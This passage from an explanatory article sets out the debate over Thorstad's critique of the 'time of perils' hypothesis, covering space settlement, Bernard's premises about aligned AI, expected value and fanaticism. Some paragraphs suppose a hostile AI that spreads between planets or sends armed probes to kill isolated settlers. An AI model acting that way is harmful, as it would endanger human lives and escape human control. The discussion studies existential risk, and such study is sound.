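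The new version also limits the case for speed. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, progress can be too fast if running many dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another. The new abstract still relies on a planner who becomes more willing to pay for safety as wealth grows, so the objection about optimal policy remains.

### Space settlement

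Sagan believed that every surviving civilisation must settle other worlds to stay alive, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity has no other realistic way to survive in the long term. They reason that a single disaster can destroy everyone on one planet but probably not everyone on many. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. But if there were also a 1% chance of a disaster that destroyed every settlement, building more settlements could not reduce the total risk below 1%.

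Thorstad argues that the largest risks would threaten settlements on other planets as well as Earth. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. His estimate for climate change, another danger that settlements might escape, is only one in 1,000. Thorstad doubts that people capable of killing everyone on Earth with an engineered disease would be unable to get it to Mars. Settlements around other stars might be safer, since nothing travels faster than light and they could have years to prepare for an approaching danger. But spreading that far would take many millennia, too long for pessimists whose argument requires the danger to end soon.

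A reader of Thorstad's forum post thought that people could spread much faster. If they founded a lasting colony on Mars within about a century, and every colony then founded another each century, the number of colonies would double each century. Thorstad replied that this would mean over a million settlements within twenty centuries, although even the nearest star system is more than four light years away. The reader answered that colonies didn't need other stars, or even planets, since people could live on asteroids or in large artificial habitats. In the reader's view, about ten colonies would be enough to protect humanity from any disaster not deliberately aimed at all of them, and people would have that many within about five centuries at that rate of growth.

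The two also disagreed about disease. The reader expected colonies to control their air carefully and to learn of an epidemic on Earth before it reached them. Thorstad agreed that COVID-19 would probably not have reached Mars, but said pessimists fear something worse, such as a virus that infects everyone unnoticed before it becomes deadly. Another reader pointed out that much of the risk from engineered diseases may come from laboratory accidents, which distant colonies would be more likely to escape.

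In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum post from April 2024, Rendall argues that humanity could have a long future even if only a small minority of its space settlements survived. Long distances would make war difficult and leave settlements with less to fight about. Ord warns that some dangers, such as hostile artificial intelligence, could spread between planets as information, but Rendall replies that someone has to receive the information. Some groups would probably leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and would cut off contact with everyone else.

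Commenters on the post doubted that isolation would protect settlers. They argued that an artificial intelligence that wanted to kill everyone could send armed probes, which need no help from anyone at the destination, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. They added that other planets are so hostile that settlers would depend on advanced technology, and probably on supplies from Earth for a long time. Rendall replied that few attackers would have any motive to hunt down distant, isolated settlers, and that defenders who saw an attack coming would probably have the advantage.

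Another commenter argued that settlement could make extinction more likely. If some invention could destroy life throughout the galaxy, such as self-replicating machines that consume every planet they reach, each new civilisation would add another chance that someone would build it. Rendall accepts that expansion might create worse dangers than today's and does not claim that people should attempt it. Even on Rendall's more hopeful view, settlement would make humanity much safer only once some colonies could survive without Earth, and nobody in the exchange could show when that would be.

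## Whether AI would end the danger, and how probable a lasting fall must be

Many people who think the danger will end expect artificial intelligence to end it, but Thorstad sets this argument aside. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he mentions that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk, but says this raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. In the forum post, he says that if the other arguments fail, it matters even more whether this one succeeds.

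### How AI could lower the risk

The argument is that an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably acts as people want it to, could detect and stop hostile AI, engineered diseases and preparations for war if it became far more capable than any rival. It could also enforce treaties indefinitely, whereas human governments change their policies and eventually collapse.

The sensors, barriers and local manufacturing mentioned earlier come from a longer list by the researcher Carl Shulman, which *Time of perils* reproduces. Shulman thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Shulman also expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, space settlement to protect them from local disasters, and aligned AI to block misaligned AI and many other threats. Advanced technology would also make policies stable. For example, AI police could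 enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50%, and expects the world to keep changing until it settles into some stable condition. That expectation is a better reason to predict stability than safety, because extinction is also stable, and so is an inescapable dictatorship, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe.

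Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, adds a reason to think the danger from AI itself would pass. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be dangerous mainly when it first arrives. If humanity survives its arrival, or if such AI proves impossible, that risk may never return. Nuclear war, by contrast, remains possible as long as the weapons exist, so its cumulative risk keeps growing.

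Eliminating the risk from AI would remove only part of the danger. Thorstad pointed out in a forum comment that Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from engineered diseases and other, less familiar man-made dangers at 8.6%. If the AI risk disappeared and the other risks stayed the same, humanity would last only about eleven more centuries on average. AI would therefore have to suppress the other dangers too, and do so permanently. One reader of the forum post doubted that an AI could keep good values for millions of years, or cooperate with AI systems in distant settlements if their values differed from its own.

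Warnings that AI may soon cause a catastrophe concern only whether the risk is high now. They could be right whether or not the risk later falls for people who survive.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a blog post, Thorstad says he finds the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk implausible at the outset and poorly supported. According to Chappell, a philosopher who has criticised Thorstad's argument, Thorstad has also called the idea that superintelligent AI might make the world much safer "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". If AI never becomes that powerful, it will neither destroy humanity nor protect it. But pessimists who fear AI because of its power have more reason than Thorstad to think that an aligned system could protect people.

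### Bernard's eighteen premises

Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for Rethink Priorities, sets out four claims that someone might have to believe to accept the whole argument from AI: that existential risk is high now and people can reduce it, that aligned AI will permanently bring it down to a very low level, that the long future that follows will be valuable, and that securing that future is overwhelmingly important morally.

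Bernard divides these claims into 18 premises, five of which concern the lasting fall in risk. AI must be able to deal with every other existential risk, prevent hostile AI and stay aligned indefinitely. Bad actors must never control it, and unforeseen dangers must never destroy humanity. Bernard suspects that even advanced AI might be unable to prevent supervolcanic eruptions or wars between great powers, and that developers might have to make AI less capable to make it safe. People might also refuse the surveillance needed to stop biological attacks.

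Bernard concludes that a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, and suggests that people who rely on it must let probabilities below 1% guide their decisions. To illustrate, Bernard supposes that all 18 premises are necessary and independent. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%.

Bernard calls the report a brainstorming exercise, doesn't defend a credence for any premise, and warns readers not to take these numbers seriously. Some premises may be unnecessary, and many are correlated, since an AI that could stop engineered diseases could probably stop hostile AI too. Companies have since built AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the premises that such systems would exist seem more likely than they did in 2023.

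The time of perils hypothesis also requires much less than the full list of premises, which includes some about aliens and animal welfare. Pessimists already accept that risk is high, so the five premises about a lasting fall in risk matter most to them. Assuming independence again, the chance that all five are true is 24% if each has a 75% chance of being true, and 3% if each has a 50% chance.

### Why a small chance might be enough

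Pessimists may not need a lasting fall in risk to be likely. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, objects that Thorstad, in his working paper, goes straight from judging the hypothesis "probably false" to doubting the importance of reducing existential risk. An expected value calculation includes every possibility, so a forecast with a 1% chance of being right can dominate the result if it involves enough value. Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that people who avert one catastrophe would avoid all the others until they achieved it. Together these assumptions divide the value of reducing risk by 100, which makes little difference if the future could contain 10^52 people.

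Shulman makes the same point with a result from the climate economist Martin Weitzman. Economists use discount rates to give less weight to later years, and a constant risk of extinction has the same effect. Weitzman found that people who are unsure which rate is right should discount the far future at close to the lowest plausible rate, rather than at the average, because the higher rates give it almost no weight.

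Two estimates that Rendall cites illustrate this. Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's figure, 0.01% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting that long. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, which corresponds to a constant risk of 0.017% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Doubt about the low rate therefore reduces the expected value of the far future only in proportion. A 50% credence in the low rate halves that value, and a 1% credence divides it by 100.

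The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20% for two centuries and people can cut this century's risk by 10%. The table shows what the possibility of a later fall adds to the value of the cut:

| Post-peril risk per century | Certain to fall | 50% credence | 1% credence | One-in-a-million credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16v | 8v | 0.16v | 0.000016v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 80v | 1.6v | 0.00016v |
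| One in 100 million | 1.6 million v | 800,000v | 16,000v | 1.6v |

If the risk never fell, the cut would be worth 0.1v. A 1% credence in a fall to 0.01% therefore makes the cut about 17 times as valuable. A one-in-a-million credence makes almost no difference unless the post-peril risk is near one in 100 million per century, at which humanity would last ten billion years on average. Chappell is right that the hypothesis can matter without being probable. But 1.6v is not astronomical, so a 1% credence supports the astronomical value thesis only if the post-peril risk is far below 0.01% or later centuries are worth much more than this one.

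A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post noticed that this reply changes the argument for reducing risk. The original argument assumed only that dangerous technology threatens a large future population, while the new one also assumes that some technology can remove nearly all other risks. The new argument will not persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is possible.

### Thorstad's answer

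In a forum comment in 2022, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million credence in a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, give reducing risk an astronomical value. He answers that doubt about the hypothesis combines with other doubts to shrink that value, which he calls "shedding zeroes". Suppose the best project for the long-term future at first seems 10^15 times better than the best project for people alive today. A credence of one in 100,000 in the time of perils reduces that advantage to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory, and about whether the future will be good at all, reduce it further.

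How much this matters depends on the size of the advantage. Chappell quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney, who have the impression that some people put it at 10 to 1 or less and others at 10,000 to 1 or more. If someone arrived at 10,000 to 1 by assuming that the time of perils hypothesis is true, giving the hypothesis a 1% probability instead would lower the ratio to about 100 to 1, while a one-in-a-million probability would eliminate the advantage.

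Thorstad also points out that risk might fall and later rise again, since people will keep inventing dangerous technologies and choosing reckless leaders. If the post-peril risk were 0.01% in most centuries but returned to 20% in one century out of every fifty, humanity would last about 240 centuries on average after the perilous period, instead of 10,000, and the 10% cut would be worth about 4v instead of 160v.

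Above all, Thorstad wants people to argue for the probabilities they assign. In the 2025 post he criticises what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which people give a claim a probability such as 1% without offering new evidence. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Critics of the wager reply that we can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad likewise imagines a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would probably put its probability below 10^-100. Since competing forecasts can't all be true, most must have very low probabilities. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis deserves a probability even as high as 10^-15.

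In reply, Chappell wrote that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils, and that he used the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He also thinks neither side may treat its own starting probabilities as the default. Another commenter gave a more specific reason to treat the two forecasts differently: people want to avoid extinction and will work to prevent it, while hardly anyone wants endless carols. Wanting safety makes it more likely than an arbitrary outcome, though failures of cooperation between countries show that it doesn't guarantee safety.

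Thorstad also makes the hypothesis look less likely than it should to a pessimist. One of the claims he combines is that existential risk this century is 10–20%. Pessimists already believe this, so they need to ask only how likely the other claims are if it is true. There are also many possible futures in which risk falls to 0.01% or less, whereas endless carols are a single, very specific one.

### Fanaticism

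In this debate, fanaticism means letting tiny probabilities of vast gains decide what to do. Some thinkers avoid it by ignoring any probability below a threshold. Thorstad mentions thresholds of one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 5 × 10^-16 from the philosopher Bradley Monton.

A 1% credence in lasting safety is far above all three thresholds, but the chance that a particular action secures a long future is smaller. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If we take that minimum and a 1% chance that humanity would then reach lasting safety, the spending has a one in ten million chance of securing a very long future. That is low enough for Condorcet and Borel to ignore, but not for Monton.

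Bentham's Bulldog goes further, arguing that any chance of creating infinite value outweighs everything else. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that people can create infinite value, since they can reach only a finite amount of space. He also notes that philosophers still disagree about how to make decisions involving infinities. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post added that if one action has infinite expected value, every action does, because some chance of infinite value remains whatever people do.

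### What survival reveals about risk

A reader of Thorstad's forum post argued that people should expect the risk to be lower in later centuries, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. If humanity is still here in 80 centuries, the risk was probably below 10% all along, since humanity would be unlikely to survive a 10% risk of extinction 79 times in a row.

For example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk is 20% per century forever or 0.1% per century forever. The expected risk for this century is about 10%. Humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries in the first case and a 99% chance in the second. Anyone still alive after ten centuries should therefore be about 90% confident that the risk is 0.1%, and the expected risk falls to about 2%. After twenty centuries it is about 0.3%.

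In this example the world never becomes safer, because the true risk is constant in both cases and only the estimate of it falls. In the Simple Model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v at either level of risk, so it is also worth 0.1v to someone who doesn't know which level is the true one.

It is easy to overestimate this value by multiplying two averages. On average, the cut adds about one percentage point to the chance of surviving this century, and survival is worth about 500v. Multiplying the two gives 5v, which is fifty times too high. This happens because the cut prevents far more extinctions if the risk is 20%, but nearly all the value lies in the future where the risk is 0.1%. A participant in the forum discussion described this mistake as borrowing the reduction in risk from one kind of world and the valuable future from another.

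The difference between a falling risk and a falling estimate also matters for an exchange in the comments on Chappell's post. A reader, tobycrisford, objected that anyone with a 10% credence in the time of perils must be implausibly sure that humanity would survive some distant century if it got that far. tobycrisford later withdrew the objection, because the risk only has to fall in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. If it were 2% in the 50th century, 1% in the 100th and so on, the expected length of the future would still be infinite.

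If the true risk declines like this, reducing it today is enormously valuable. But someone who thinks the risk is constant, and considers every level from 0% to 100% equally likely, would end up with almost the same estimates for later centuries. For that person, the 10% cut is worth only 0.1v. The argument from survival therefore can't restore the astronomical value thesis on its own, and pessimists still need a reason to think the danger itself will fall.

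### Whether a risk that has risen will fall

Thorstad considers the time of perils an unusual path for any quantity to follow. Existential risk would have to rise quickly, soon drop to an almost unnoticeable level and stay there forever. He thinks that without specific evidence for a fall, most people would give such a path a probability below one in a million, or perhaps one in a billion.

One reader replied that every alternative is surprising too. Humanity's long history suggests that the risk was low in the past, and pessimists think it is high now, so it has already risen once. It can now either stay high or fall, and the reader saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high. The reader would not put the chance of a fall below 10% without a strong argument.

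Another participant pointed out that Thorstad doubts only that risk will fall quickly to a very low level. Risk could also keep rising, move in cycles or wander at random. If large changes are rare, people who have just seen one should expect the new level to last. The reader admitted overlooking cycles and accepted that such considerations might lower the credence to between 10% and 0.1%, which is still far above one in a million.

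The reader also compared humanity with a person who gets a dangerous infection. Survivors usually return to roughly their earlier risk of death and rarely fall far below it. Humanity's earlier risk came from nature, and Ord puts it at about one in 10,000 per century. A return to that level would make the 10% cut worth 160v in the example above. But the comparison doesn't support a risk of one in 100 million, which a one-in-a-million credence requires. The other side doubted that a danger caused by technology resembles a temporary illness, and noted that the comparison includes only survivors.

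Rendall puts the chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5–10%. When a commenter asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, Rendall answered that the estimate was a subjective judgement, though 0.5% seemed too low. The participant who had raised the other possible paths thought such estimates had little use if they left out AI, because the danger comes from technology and the danger's future depends on how technology develops.
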